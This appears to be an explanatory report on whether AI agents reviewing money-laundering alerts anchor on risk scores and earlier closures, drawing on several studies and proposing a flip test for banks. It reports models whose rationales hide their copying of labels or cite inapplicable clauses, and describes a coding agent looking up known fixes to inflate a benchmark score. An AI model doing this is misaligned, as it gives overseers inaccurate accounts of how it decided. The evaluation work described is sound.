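With the pipeline's prompt, its regular judge followed the risk score on nearly every case in all three groups. The largest model followed it far less on the cases with readable facts, where the score's effect fell to 15 points. On the Bitcoin transactions, all four models followed the score on every pair.

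Part of this effect comes from the pipeline's prompt, which instructs the judge to do what the test measures. A neutral prompt roughly halved the effect for the regular judge and reduced it to between 5 and 10 points for the other three models on the laundering patterns. The smallest Llama model still followed the score about half the time when the prompt described it as uncertain.

A zero in this table doesn't always mean that the model judged independently. Qwen2.5 14B scored zero on the Bitcoin transactions with the neutral prompt because it flagged none of them. A bank that runs a flip test should also check that the agent's decisions differ between good and bad cases.

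Chaughule and colleagues also tried five scores between 0.1 and 0.9 on a separate set of 120 Bitcoin transactions. The regular judge flagged nothing at 0.1 or 0.3, 15% of runs at 0.5, and everything at 0.7 and 0.9. It also flagged everything when the researchers hid the score, so showing it a low score was enough to switch it from flagging every case to clearing every case.

### When is it reasonable to follow the score?

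Following the score on the Bitcoin transactions may have been sensible. With the score removed, the regular judge flagged 89% of the 24 illicit transactions and 87% of the licit ones, so it could barely distinguish them using the unnamed numbers. The detector gives a randomly chosen illicit transaction a higher score than a randomly chosen licit one 87% of the time. A reviewer who can read only the score isn't anchored by using it, and Chaughule and colleagues accept that deferring to such a detector is not irrational when the evidence is unreadable.

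It is less clear how much an agent should defer to the detector, because datasets of this kind tend to make detectors look more accurate than they are. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, found that the published measurements for each wallet address summarise its whole history, including activity after the date when a detector would have to decide. When they rebuilt the measurements from earlier activity only and tested on later addresses, a standard model's F1 score on illicit addresses fell from 0.846 to 0.291. F1 combines the share of illicit addresses a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

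Chaughule and colleagues split their data by date, but Šafář and colleagues found that many of the transaction measurements include totals for the addresses involved, taken after the whole period had ended. Splitting by date doesn't remove this later information, so the 87% may be too high.

Even sensible deference makes the judge's verdict worth little as a second opinion, for the same reason that a copied closure is.

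The laundering patterns allow a harder test, because the facts were readable and the right answer was known. Chaughule and colleagues examined the runs in which the score contradicted the facts, with 0.10 on a violating case or 0.90 on a compliant one. The regular judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, Qwen2.5 14B in 42% and Llama 3.1 70B in 16%. These rates almost match the score effects for the same cases, as they would if the models were right whenever the score and the facts agreed. In that case, nearly all of the score's influence comes from turning correct verdicts into wrong ones.

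If the ceramics importer's file contained a teller's note that the owner had asked how to keep deposits below the reporting threshold, a model that behaved like the regular judge would usually still clear the alert, given its risk score of 0.2. That mistake couldn't be excused by saying the file was unreadable.

The importer's file falls between the two kinds of test case. An agent can compare the deposits with the $40,000 estimate, but the records are inconclusive. The team wrote the laundering cases itself, and several of the violating ones paraphrase the clause they break, so the cases are much clearer than a typical alert. A model that ignored the score in those cases might still rely on it for the importer.

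### Would newer models do better?

The four models date from 2024, and even the largest is far weaker than the models banks can now buy. Newer open models handle readable alerts quite well. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) gave three of them a written policy and thousands of alerts about made-up customers, some of whom represented people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. The models compared names and dates of birth. They assessed the date of birth correctly in more than 98% of alerts and failed to escalate about 2% of the listed people. One model cleared some alerts despite recommending escalation in its rationale.

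Huyut's files contained no risk score, so the experiment can't show whether these models would resist a misleading one. It does suggest that a newer agent could interpret the importer's deposits better than the smallest Llama model's weak reading would imply.

Some evidence from outside compliance suggests that larger commercial models also move towards earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average grade of 5.00 when the prompt included no earlier score and about 4.36 when it included an earlier, lower one. The researchers chose this piece because it showed a strong effect, so the result is weak evidence of how common the effect is. Two larger Llama models showed a weak effect or none.

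### Which part made the decision?

A judge that copies the score does harm only if something depends on its verdict. To test whether the final flags do, Chaughule and colleagues measured how much each part of the pipeline contributed to them. They fixed the evidence for each of 120 cases, then switched the judge, the gate and the fixed rule on and off in every combination. When switched off, the judge abstains, the gate lets every verdict through, and the rule never fires.

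A part's credit is how much switching it on changes the chance of a flag, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be switched on. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

| What happens in the case | Judge | Gate | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule fires and the judge would not have flagged | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The rule fires, and the judge also flags with the gate's approval | ½ | 0 | ½ |
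| The judge flags, the gate cancels the flag and the rule doesn't fire | ½ | −½ | 0 |

In the last row, switching on the judge adds a flag only if the gate is still off, so the judge's average credit is one half. Switching on the gate removes that flag if the judge is already on and otherwise changes nothing, so the gate's average credit is minus one half. The credits add up to zero because the final result is no flag.

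Across the 120 cases, the pipeline's average probability of flagging a transaction was 0.587. The fixed rule accounted for 0.554 of this, about 94%. The judge added 0.119 and the gate subtracted 0.087. The judge's entire contribution came from licit transactions, where every flag is a false alarm, and the gate cancelled most of those flags.

The judge therefore copied the score, but this barely changed which transactions the pipeline flagged. Raising the score that the judge saw from the bottom of the range to the top changed the chance of a final flag by about 4 percentage points with the regular judge and not at all with Qwen2.5 14B. The score had a much larger effect on suspicious activity reports, mainly through the fixed cut-off of 0.70, which doesn't involve the judge.

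Most of the flags occurred because a linked wallet had scored at least 0.90. Rewriting the judge's prompt or using a better model as the judge would have changed few of those flags. The justification in the file cites regulations, and an analyst who read it would naturally take it as the reason for the flag.

The rule that made the decisions was not good at identifying illicit transactions. Forty of the 120 transactions were linked to wallets that the dataset labels illicit, but only 8 of the transactions were themselves illicit. The rule flagged 31 of the 40, including 4 of the 8. In a separate test on 74 later transactions that the detector had scored below 0.5, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 licit ones. Illicit transactions were about 1.2 times as likely to be flagged, a difference that could be due to chance. At the invented bank, where 2% of alerts are suspicious,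 evidence that weak would raise the chance that an alert is suspicious to about 2.5%, compared with 25% after an escalation by the first reviewer.

The judge flagged none of those 74 on its own, as one would expect if it was following their low scores. Hiding the scores from the judge did not fix the pipeline, partly because the investigating agent had already seen them while collecting the evidence.

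The judge looked even less important in the first runs because the researchers had not set how much text the model could read, and the server cut off long prompts without warning. When they reproduced the fault on the 120 cases with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of them. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it always returned one. A bank could easily miss this kind of fault because the fixed rule keeps producing flags even when the judge returns no verdict.

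The team also ran the pipeline on synthetic bank transfers with amounts and currencies that a model can read. The judge alone flagged 13 of 40 lawful transfers that the detector had scored above 0.5, and none of 40 below it. The researchers take this as further evidence that the judge follows the score. It is weaker evidence than the flip test because these were the detector's own scores, and the judge may have flagged transfers for the same features that raised their scores.

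### Real clauses that do not apply

The justifications had another fault, which the pipeline's checks could not catch. Chaughule and colleagues kept the facts of each laundering case but replaced its rule clauses with ones about a different kind of laundering. They also hid the score, so the judge had only the facts and the wrong rules.

The regular judge still flagged 90% of the violating cases, compared with 100% when the clauses were correct. Llama 3.1 70B flagged at least 97% under either prompt. The rate fell sharply only for Qwen2.5 14B with the neutral prompt, from 99% to 41%.

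These flags may well have been correct, because the facts were plainly suspicious whichever clause was in the retrieved text, but the citations were wrong. Llama 3.1 70B quoted one of the inapplicable clauses word for word in 103 of its 138 flags, Qwen2.5 14B in 87 of 98 and the regular judge in 50 of 123. All these quotations passed the pipeline's citation check, which only tests whether the quoted words appear in the retrieved text. A rationale for the importer could pass in the same way by quoting a genuine clause about shell companies.

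The pipeline's search often missed relevant clauses. On the laundering cases, it found only 14% of the clauses relevant to the case, while searches built from the facts found 52%. The risk score influenced the search terms, and the search returned the same clauses for a violating case and its lawful twin.

*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) reports a similar weakness in five models across 20 areas of regulation. Many correct verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule, swapped it for another or reversed its meaning. The verdicts changed far more often when the outcome depended on the rule, so the models could use rules but often reached the right answer without them. An accurate quotation therefore shows an auditor that the clause exists, but the auditor still has to check whether it applies to the customer.

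### Two other pipelines

Chaughule and colleagues tried similar interventions on two systems published by other teams. The first, *OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025), looks for intruders in system logs. A graph model picks out suspicious groups of events, and a language model then writes a report about the attack. Chaughule and colleagues gave the language model 26 groups, 8 malicious and 18 benign, including some that the graph model would have discarded. It described an attack in every one. It still called all 26 malicious after they removed the alert wording from the prompt and asked directly whether each group was malicious or benign. The report would therefore have appeared to confirm whatever the graph model selected.

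The second system traces stolen cryptocurrency. In *RiskTagger* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model grades each address as high, medium, low or no suspicion, and its grades matched experts' grades for 84.1% of a sample of 113 addresses. But the published code gives every address graded high, medium or low the same final label, and drops those graded as no suspicion. The negative label comes only from a fixed rule that skips some addresses.

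In a test of 40 addresses, half of them linked to a large theft from the exchange Bybit, 21 grades changed when "high risk" tags were added to the input. The same number changed when the input was run again without the tags, so the tags had no measurable effect beyond chance. The final label changed for at most one address in each group of 20.

In both audits, Chaughule and colleagues used small samples and replaced the system's original language model with a small Llama model. The language model in either system might do better as first designed. But RiskTagger's conversion of grades into labels is written into its code, so a better model would not change it.

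## Do models defer to an earlier verdict that nothing is wrong?

An earlier verdict of "closed, false positive" is itself a disposition, unlike a risk score. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants an earlier closure in a money-laundering case and checks whether the agent's disposition changes. *AMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate laundered cryptocurrency, starts each case with an identifier, a blockchain, a time window and some initial transfers, but no earlier verdict. The experiment would be easy to build, because Torres and colleagues already include earlier dispositions in their model's input.

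The closest experiments concern code review, auditing, general-knowledge questions and hospital notes. They provide evidence about how language models respond to earlier verdicts, but none tests a compliance agent.

Wrong closures are as hard to notice in network security as in banking. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that a closed alert may get no further review, so a real attack continues undetected, whereas a needless escalation only wastes analysts' time. *REFINE* (2026) tunes an agent to close as many harmless security alerts as possible, as long as it still catches every high-risk alert in the tuning set. If the labels in such a set come from analysts' past decisions, an attack they wrongly closed counts as harmless.

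### The same code, marked safe or vulnerable

Code review resembles alert review in that a model reads a record, decides whether something is wrong with it, and may find an earlier verdict attached. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models the same functions, which are short blocks of code, and changed one sentence in the prompt, which said that an automated security analysis had marked the code either SAFE or VULNERABLE. The C and C++ functions came in 435 pairs, each with a version containing a known security flaw and a version in which programmers had fixed it. Another 2,212 functions, in Java and Python, all contained flaws.

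The earlier verdict shifted detection by 23.5% on average. This figure is the share of flawed functions a model caught with the VULNERABLE label minus the share it caught with the SAFE label, divided by the share it caught with no label. A model that catches 60% with no label, 64% with the VULNERABLE label and 50% with the SAFE label would score 14 ÷ 60, or 23%. The average ignores the direction of the change, although two models moved away from the label. The table gives the VULNERABLE-minus-SAFE differences for C and C++ in percentage points.

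| Model | Flawed functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | +41 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | +32 |
| Qwen3 Coder | +28 | +24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25 | +20 |
| LLaMA 4 | +9 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +5 |
| Mistral 3 | −9 | −14 |
| GPT 5.2 | −9 | −11 |

GPT 5.2 went against the label, catching fewer flaws when the code was marked VULNERABLE. Mistral 3 did follow the label when the researchers worded it more mildly, saying only that the code had or had not passed its security checks.

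In five of the six models that followed both wordings, the milder wording cut the effect of the reassuring label from about 11 points to 4 but left the effect of the alarming label at about 8. An agent might therefore give more weight to "closed, false positive" than to a field that records only that no report followed.

In the table, detection and false alarms rise and fall together. Shahriar and colleagues found the same pattern across the other cues they tried, such as the reputation of the code's author. With those cues, each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. They conclude that these cues change how readily a model flags code but do not make it better at finding flaws.

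That conclusion is less secure than the close match suggests. Half the C and C++ functions were flawed, and only 49% to 55% of the ones the models flagged were flawed, about what guessing would produce. A model that can hardly tell flawed code from fixed code will flag more of both whenever something makes it readier to flag, so a close match was almost inevitable. The results are little evidence of how a label would affect a model that is good at the task.

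Following the label isn't necessarily anchoring. Every function in the experiment appeared with both labels, so the labels carried no information, but the models couldn't know that. The study therefore measures how much weight models give a label, but not whether that would be too much weight for a label that is usually right.

Shahriar and colleagues argue that the models were using the context as a shortcut, since a closer look at sound code would not turn up flaws. Their best evidence is the reasons the models gave. GPT 5.2 cleared nine flawed functions when it had no information about the author, but flagged them when told the author was a senior security engineer. It identified the real flaw in only two, was partly right about two more, and named a wrong one in the other five, so checking only the verdicts would have made all nine look like improvements.

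Earlier verdicts mattered most for flaws that a reviewer has to reason about, such as an error that occurs only in a particular sequence of steps. The explicit label shifted detection of these flaws by about 20 points on average, compared with 13 for flaws with a recognisable pattern. The ceramics importer's alert involves both, since nine deposits just under $10,000 are a pattern, but deciding whether a busy season explains them takes judgement.

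### Checking alarms and trusting assurances

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested responses to claims about specific lines of code instead of overall verdicts, and found that models treat reassuring claims differently from warnings. They wrote a program that lists the risky operations in a function and notes which safety checks protect each one and which are missing, then falsified some of the notes.

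| Version of the function | What the notes claim | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | The truth about the operation that the later fix protects | Vulnerable |
| Flawed | A false assurance that the missing check exists | Vulnerable |
| Fixed | The truth about the same operation | Safe |
| Fixed | A false alarm that the check is missing | Safe |

The study compares false and true notes about the same operations, so the notes differ only in whether they are true. A model could refute every false note by reading the function. One false assurance cited a check on a line that only returned an error code. The whole study covers 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits.

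True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, while false assurances had a larger effect. DeepSeek's chat model caught 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true and 64% when they contained a false assurance. In a later test of seven newer models, the assurances significantly lowered detection in four, by 13 to 19 points, with the largest drops in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and they sometimes raised it. DeepSeek's chat model correctly cleared 67% of the fixed functions when the notes were true and 79% when they were false alarms. A false alarm led the model to examine the relevant operation, where it found the check described as missing. In its answers, the model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, which it more often repeated as facts before moving on.

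Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this difference, because a model that flags nearly everything has little room to respond to another alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on flawed functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on fixed functions

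asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

For DeepSeek's chat model, the assurances moved verdicts about 0.11 towards "safe". The alarms moved them about 0.12 away from "vulnerable", a shift of −0.12. Subtracting the second shift from the first gives an asymmetry of about 0.23. If notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, the two shifts would be about equal and the asymmetry would be near zero.

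The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from their first four configurations, so they wrote down their prediction and analysis before testing the seven newer models. This kept them from fitting the analysis to the new data, though nobody outside the team recorded the prediction's date. The average asymmetry across the seven models was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive in all of them except Kimi K2.6, which flags almost everything.

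The size of the effect is less certain. On a fresh set of 300 pairs, DeepSeek's chat model lost only 6 points to false assurances, which could be chance, while Qwen-plus, which had seemed unaffected, lost 11. Across Liu and Gao's pooled sets, each model lost about 8 points. The 19-point drop is the top of the range.

False assurances might be harder to disprove than false alarms, since a model refutes an alarm by finding a check and an assurance by establishing that no check exists. Liu and Gao tested this by asking DeepSeek's chat model to verify the claims one at a time. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so its misses in the original audits came mostly from not verifying the claims. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because the model was still more likely to refute every false claim about a function when the claims were alarms. Verifying claims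 separately also helped when the researchers built it into the audit, but the benefit was clear for only one of the two models they tried.

At the invented bank, this kind of trust would matter most among the 9,350 closed alerts. A careful second reviewer finds 32 of the 40 suspicious alerts that the first reviewer wrongly closed. If a reassuring note lowered detection by 8 percentage points, the second reviewer would find about 29, and if it lowered detection by 19 points, about 24. The bank would probably never learn about the ones the reviewer missed, whereas a false alarm about an honest customer reaches someone who can dismiss it.

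### Do the two code studies conflict?

In Shahriar and colleagues' results, models seem to become more or less ready to flag code, while in Liu and Gao's they seem to check one kind of claim and accept the other. Both teams took their C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection of known flaws and fixes, so the kind of code probably doesn't explain the difference.

The difference probably comes from what the models could check. A label of SAFE or VULNERABLE cites no line of code, so a model can test it only by doing the whole review. With a note that a particular check is missing, the model knows where to look. Liu and Gao make the same distinction, limiting their objection to claims that a model can check against the code. No experiment has yet given the same models bare verdicts and specific claims about the same functions, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

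An upstream label can be a bare verdict, such as "Closed, false positive," or a specific assurance, such as a comment that an analyst matched a season's deposits to sales receipts. The specific comment is better evidence if it is true, but Liu and Gao's results suggest that an agent would be more likely to accept it without checking if it is false.

### An auditor's estimate under challenge

Some of the strongest models showed the opposite pattern in an auditing study. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) gave models the role of a senior associate reviewing a manufacturer's accounts. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. After the model gave its own estimate, it received a message saying that somebody thought the figure was too high or too low, with no new evidence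 or argument.

The experiment covers 9,050 challenges and twelve settings of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each challenge came from the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Wang compared each response with the model's response to a neutral message asking it to confirm or revise its figure.

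The partner's unsupported opinion significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings, and the colleague's and outside reviewer's opinions each did so in seven. The CFO had much less influence. When the CFO argued for a figure closer to management's, the GPT-6 settings, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one.

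Telling an auditor that the estimate is too high is a kind of reassurance, because it implies that management's accounts are closer to correct. GPT-6 and Opus 5.5 almost never accepted this reassurance, even from the partner, but they sometimes raised their estimates when told they were too low. Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen with reasoning on mostly changed their estimates in both directions. So the preference for good news that Liu and Gao found may not appear in the strongest models, at least in an audit.

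The materials may have encouraged this caution. Each prompt gave the audit team's expected figure, itself an earlier conclusion, and the GPT-6 settings' first estimates matched it when management offered only an explanation. When management also supplied three supporting documents, most settings moved 20 to 70% of the way towards management's figure. The upward revisions then mostly brought the estimate back to the team's figure. A model could therefore look sceptical of reassurance partly because it was deferring to the stricter audit team.

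Wang's models also gave an estimate before anybody disagreed with them, whereas an agent usually finds the old closures before it has formed a view. The cases have no correct answer, so the study measures how much the models' estimates changed, not whether they were wrong.

The models' written reasons are the closest match to a compliance rationale. When a model revised its estimate, it usually derived the new figure from the case materials and mentioned the partner who had challenged it only in a minority of cases. A compliance file written this way would present the partner's opinion as the model's own analysis.

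The distinction between interested and disinterested people could fail in a bank because the first-level analyst, who has no stake in the outcome, may only be repeating what the importer's owner said. NatWest's investigators had this problem with the relationship manager's explanations. An agent that discounts a customer's claim might accept the same claim when a bank employee repeats it.

### When several earlier opinions agree

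Case files often contain several labels that agree. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) asked four small open models questions about common misconceptions, showed them the views of six named people, and asked again. A separate classifier estimated how strongly each new answer supported a particular false claim, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The average score was 0.142 with no other views, 0.326 when all six people made the false claim, and 0.175 when three made it and three gave the correct answer. In half the trials, one of the six had a title such as "team leader". The title raised the score from 0.255 to 0.397 when all six were wrong, but made almost no difference when they were all right or divided.

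A senior title therefore made the models more likely to follow a unanimous mistake, but it did not decide their answer when the earlier opinions disagreed. If this holds for alerts, a "senior reviewer" tag would do the most harm in a file whose labels all favour closure, and a single dissenting note could matter a great deal. However, the four models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and the questions are ones that people often get wrong, so the numbers are a poor guide to how a bank's agent would behave.

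Guerra and colleagues also tested repetition and attribution separately. Repeating a claim six times without names had almost no effect on how other models rated the quality of the answers. Attributing the claim to named people lowered the ratings by 0.07 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The importer's three unsigned closure codes might therefore influence a model less than three signed comments would, even though the signed comments could all be copies of one judgement.

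The other experiment tested the model that does the grading, which rated the same answer twice, once with the six people's views visible and once without. Some models gave answers higher ratings when the people were right and lower ratings when the people were wrong, and others did the opposite. A bank that uses a second model to check its agent's rationales also has to decide whether the checker should see the old closures.

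### Does reasoning first protect the verdict?

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) found that making a model work through set criteria before it decides, a natural defence, can make the problem worse. The study asked five small models to choose the better of two summaries of the same document. Most of the pairs were paraphrases with the same content, so any strong preference between them had to come from something other than the content.

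Padding one summary with redundant text moved judges that answered directly 4 to 11 points towards it, and judges that first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency 9 to 14 points. More confident wording had much the same effect. A list of criteria may give a model more ways to reward the padding, for instance by counting it as completeness.

The results for labels are mixed. The researchers labeled each summary as written by a language model or an older program, and sometimes swapped the labels. Swapped labels hardly influenced judges that answered directly, but they strongly influenced at least one of the five, Qwen2.5-7B, when it used the criteria. Under either method, judges that had decided with swapped labels changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time once they were given the true labels, even though the summaries were the same.

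Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so the gaps between methods may be partly noise. The high rate of reversals is more informative because it shows how easily a label can settle a choice when the evidence is evenly balanced, as it is in the importer's file. The judges also substantially rewrote their explanations when labels appeared, even when the verdict stayed the same, so a changed rationale does not prove that the decision changed.

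### Unconfirmed diagnoses in hospital notes

Hospital records are the best available parallel for a file that accumulates over time. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used the records of 300 admissions. In each record, a model added to one note a possible diagnosis that the rest of the record didn't support. Another model then read the whole record and summarised the patient's stay. The comparison record contained the same rewritten note without the diagnosis.

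The main reader's summaries repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it commonly occurs with the patient's illness and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for common diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unusual ones. Longer additions seemed to be repeated more often than those of a few words. Scores for the overall quality of the summaries barely changed, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the problem.

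The readers almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of summaries stated it as confirmed. The prompt had told them to preserve any doubt in the notes, so the result doesn't show what they would do without that instruction. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the additions were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

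These diagnoses are alarms, so they are evidence that models carry claims forward, but they don't show whether models carry closures forward more readily than alarms. Closure codes also don't record doubt, so an analyst who thought a busy season probably explained the deposits may have been able to record only "false positive".

Liu and colleagues also found that including model-written summaries in a record could make later summaries less accurate. When such summaries made up half of the text, a model rated the later summary's accuracy about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale than when copied human notes or boilerplate of the same length took their place. Rewording the human notes with a model caused no such loss, so the loss came from what the summaries contained. A bank would create similar conditions if its agent read its own earlier rationales as part of the history at the next alert.

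### How far do these results apply to alerts?

Most of these experiments planted false claims or assigned labels at random. But most alert closures at a bank are correct, so following labels just as readily would do less harm there and might even be justified.

Another difference between alerts and code could weaken the protection against false alarms. A model that doubts a warning about a function looks for a safety check, and if it reads the code correctly, it finds one only when the check exists. An agent that doubts an alert about the importer looks for an innocent explanation, and it can find the sale of tableware to market traders whether or not the owner is splitting deposits. Even with code, DeepSeek's chat model rejected 45% of the true warnings when Liu and Gao asked it to verify them. A sceptical agent could therefore dismiss a first-level analyst's well-founded suspicion as easily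 as a mistaken one.

The agent's instructions may matter as much as the labels. In another experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, the prompt included a sentence saying that correctly identifying safe code keeps work moving and prevents delays from false alarms. Compared with a neutral prompt, this lowered detection of flawed C and C++ functions by about 25 points on average, and it affected all eight models. Banks adopt compliance agents largely to get through false alerts, and an agent whose prompt states this purpose could open the alert history already more willing to accept an old closure.

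## How can a bank test whether its agent copies earlier labels?

A bank can test an alert-review agent on the thousands of alerts its analysts have already closed, counting how often the agent reaches the same decisions. If the agent can read those decisions, it can match them by copying instead of judging the alerts itself.

### Why agreement with old decisions proves little

Hawk, which sells compliance software, published a test of this kind. Its customer Alviere ran Hawk's agent on three months of past alerts from four business lines and compared the results with its own analysts' decisions. According to Hawk's *Agentic AI for AML Investigations*, the agent recommended closing 98% of the alerts that analysts had called false positives, and it escalated every confirmed true positive.

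Hawk does not disclose how many alerts there were or whether the agent could see the old decisions. One published example mentions a counterparty's earlier record, so the agent had some compliance history. Some agents are designed to see old decisions. The consultancy EY, for instance, describes an agent that summarises a client's earlier alerts and case notes for the investigator.

The 98% could come from an agent that copies or from one that doesn't. At the invented bank, where a fresh reviewer agrees with 94.7% of the closures, a reviewer who copied the earlier decision on five in eight of them would agree with 98%. A reviewer who copied nothing but raised fewer false alarms could also reach 98%. Hawk's *AML Investigative Agent* (2026), the PDF of the case study, describes these alerts as "correctly cleared", which assumes that the analysts were always right. The agent also flagged 13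 risks that the analysts had missed, which is better evidence of independent judgement because an agent that only copied would have found none.

Nobody seems to have measured how much visible answers inflate such scores for alerts, but software researchers have measured this for coding agents. The SWE-bench Pro test consists of real bugs that programmers have already fixed, and some copies left the fixes within the agent's reach. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful ones, the agent had looked up the known fix instead of working it out. When Jain's team sealed the code's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

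The effect grows when the agent is told to inspect the history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared scores with and without the later history. When told to inspect the history, the smaller model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 17 points higher if the history contained the fixes. Alert-review agents often have such an instruction, because reading a customer's history is part of the job.

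### The flip test

A flip test avoids this problem by comparing the agent with itself. Like the hint experiments, it works without knowing the correct answers. The bank needs only past alerts and a way to control what the agent reads.

1. Save the evidence for each alert as it stood before the original decision, and have the agent's tools read from the saved copy.
2. Remove every upstream label and run the agent.
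3. Run it again on the same unlabelled file, to measure how often the disposition changes by itself.
4. Add a label such as "previously closed" and run it again.
5. Replace that label with "previously escalated" and run it once more.
6. Compare the dispositions alert by alert, then read the rationales as a separate exercise.

To save the evidence properly, a bank has to leave out everything that happened afterwards. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a test on past software failures in heavy vehicles, in which the agent saw the code as it was just before the engineers fixed it and a limited stretch of earlier history. The researchers tuned their prompts on separate incidents. Torres and colleagues took a similar precaution with alerts. Their agent could search only older cases from the training data, and the searchable text excluded records created after a decision.

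Later records can indirectly reveal the answer. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug, found that the installed software already worked, and inferred that somebody had fixed the bug. Similarly, an agent that sees an account still open a year after the alert could infer that nobody found anything wrong.

Labels are also hard to remove completely. In the ceramics importer's file, a bank would have to remove the three closure codes, the first-level note, the risk score and any old rationale that mentions an earlier review. If the agent's rationale in an unlabelled run cites a previous closure, the bank has missed something.

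The added label should have the same wording and position as in real files, since models acknowledge the same words less often when a tool returns them. Adding any line might also change the decision, so the bank can do another run with a neutral line, such as "previous alert: outcome not recorded", to check for this.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank runs its agent on 400 unlabelled alerts and the agent escalates 120. The bank can only use those 120 to test whether a closure label causes copying, because the agent already closed the rest without one. When the bank reruns the 120 without a label, the agent closes 6. When it reruns them with "previously closed" added, the agent closes 50 and mentions the earlier closure in 9 of those 50 rationales.

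| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net following rate | (50 − 6) ÷ 120 | 37% |
| Acknowledgment rate | 9 ÷ 50 | 18% |
| Unacknowledged following, before noise correction | (50 − 9) ÷ 120 | 34% |

The 6 closures on the plain rerun can be used to correct for chance, as hint studies do. If all 6 are among the 41 closures that don't name the label, unacknowledged copying falls to 35 of 120, or 29%. The acknowledgment rate rises to 9 of 44, or 20%, so the agent still doesn't acknowledge most of its copying.

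The bank should count changes alert by alert because opposite changes can cancel out in the total. If a label turned 20 escalations into closures and 20 closures into escalations, the agent would still escalate 120 alerts. Some models go against labels, as GPT 5.2 did in the code-review study.

The bank also needs to know whether 50 against 6 could be luck. McNemar's test suits this comparison because it uses pairs of results for the same alert. It ignores alerts that end the same way in both runs and counts those that differ. If the label had no effect, closures that occurred only with the label (*b*) would be about as common as closures that occurred only on the rerun (*c*):

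z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

The bank should compare the labelled run with the plain rerun. It selected the 120 alerts because the agent escalated them the first time, so some are borderline cases that the agent would close on a second try even without labels. Both later runs include those cases, so they don't bias the comparison.

The totals don't show how many alerts closed in both runs. In the least favourable case, none did, so *b* is 50, *c* is 6, and z is 44 ÷ √56, or 5.9. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 100 million tests.

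The size of the effect is less certain. With 120 alerts, a rough 95% range for the net following rate is 26% to 47%. The test assumes that alerts are independent, so the bank should use only one alert per customer.

In a small pilot, the result can depend on which version of McNemar's test the bank uses. Suppose 7 alerts close only with the label and 1 closes only on the rerun. The exact version gives a p-value of 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the mid-p version gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions across 9,595 scenarios. They recommend the mid-p test and advise against the exact one because it too often misses real effects.

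Scoring the 50 rationales is a separate step, and the result depends on the scoring method. Young compared two automatic methods on the hint most like a prior disposition, and they agreed on only 51% of 650 cases. A bank can instead have two people read the 50 rationales and record whether each one mentions the closure and whether it gives the closure as a reason. If only 4 of the 9 rationales that mention the closure give it as a reason, the acknowledgment rate drops from 18% to 8%.

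### Was the agent right to follow the label?

A following rate of 37% could reflect useful reliance or anchoring. To tell them apart, the bank needs cases with known answers.

Real alerts rarely come with a correct answer that was established independently of the earlier label. The bank can write its own cases, use simulated transactions, or ask experienced reviewers to judge old alerts without seeing any label. The reviewers may be wrong, but they won't have copied their answers from the label under test.

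The bank then plants both labels on both kinds of case. Half of the labels will be wrong, and they should look exactly like real ones, with the usual codes, dates and initials. Suppose the agent escalates these numbers of alerts:

| Known answer | No label | "Previously closed" | "Previously escalated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 suspicious alerts | 80 | 40 | 92 |
| 100 harmless alerts | 10 | 5 | 30 |

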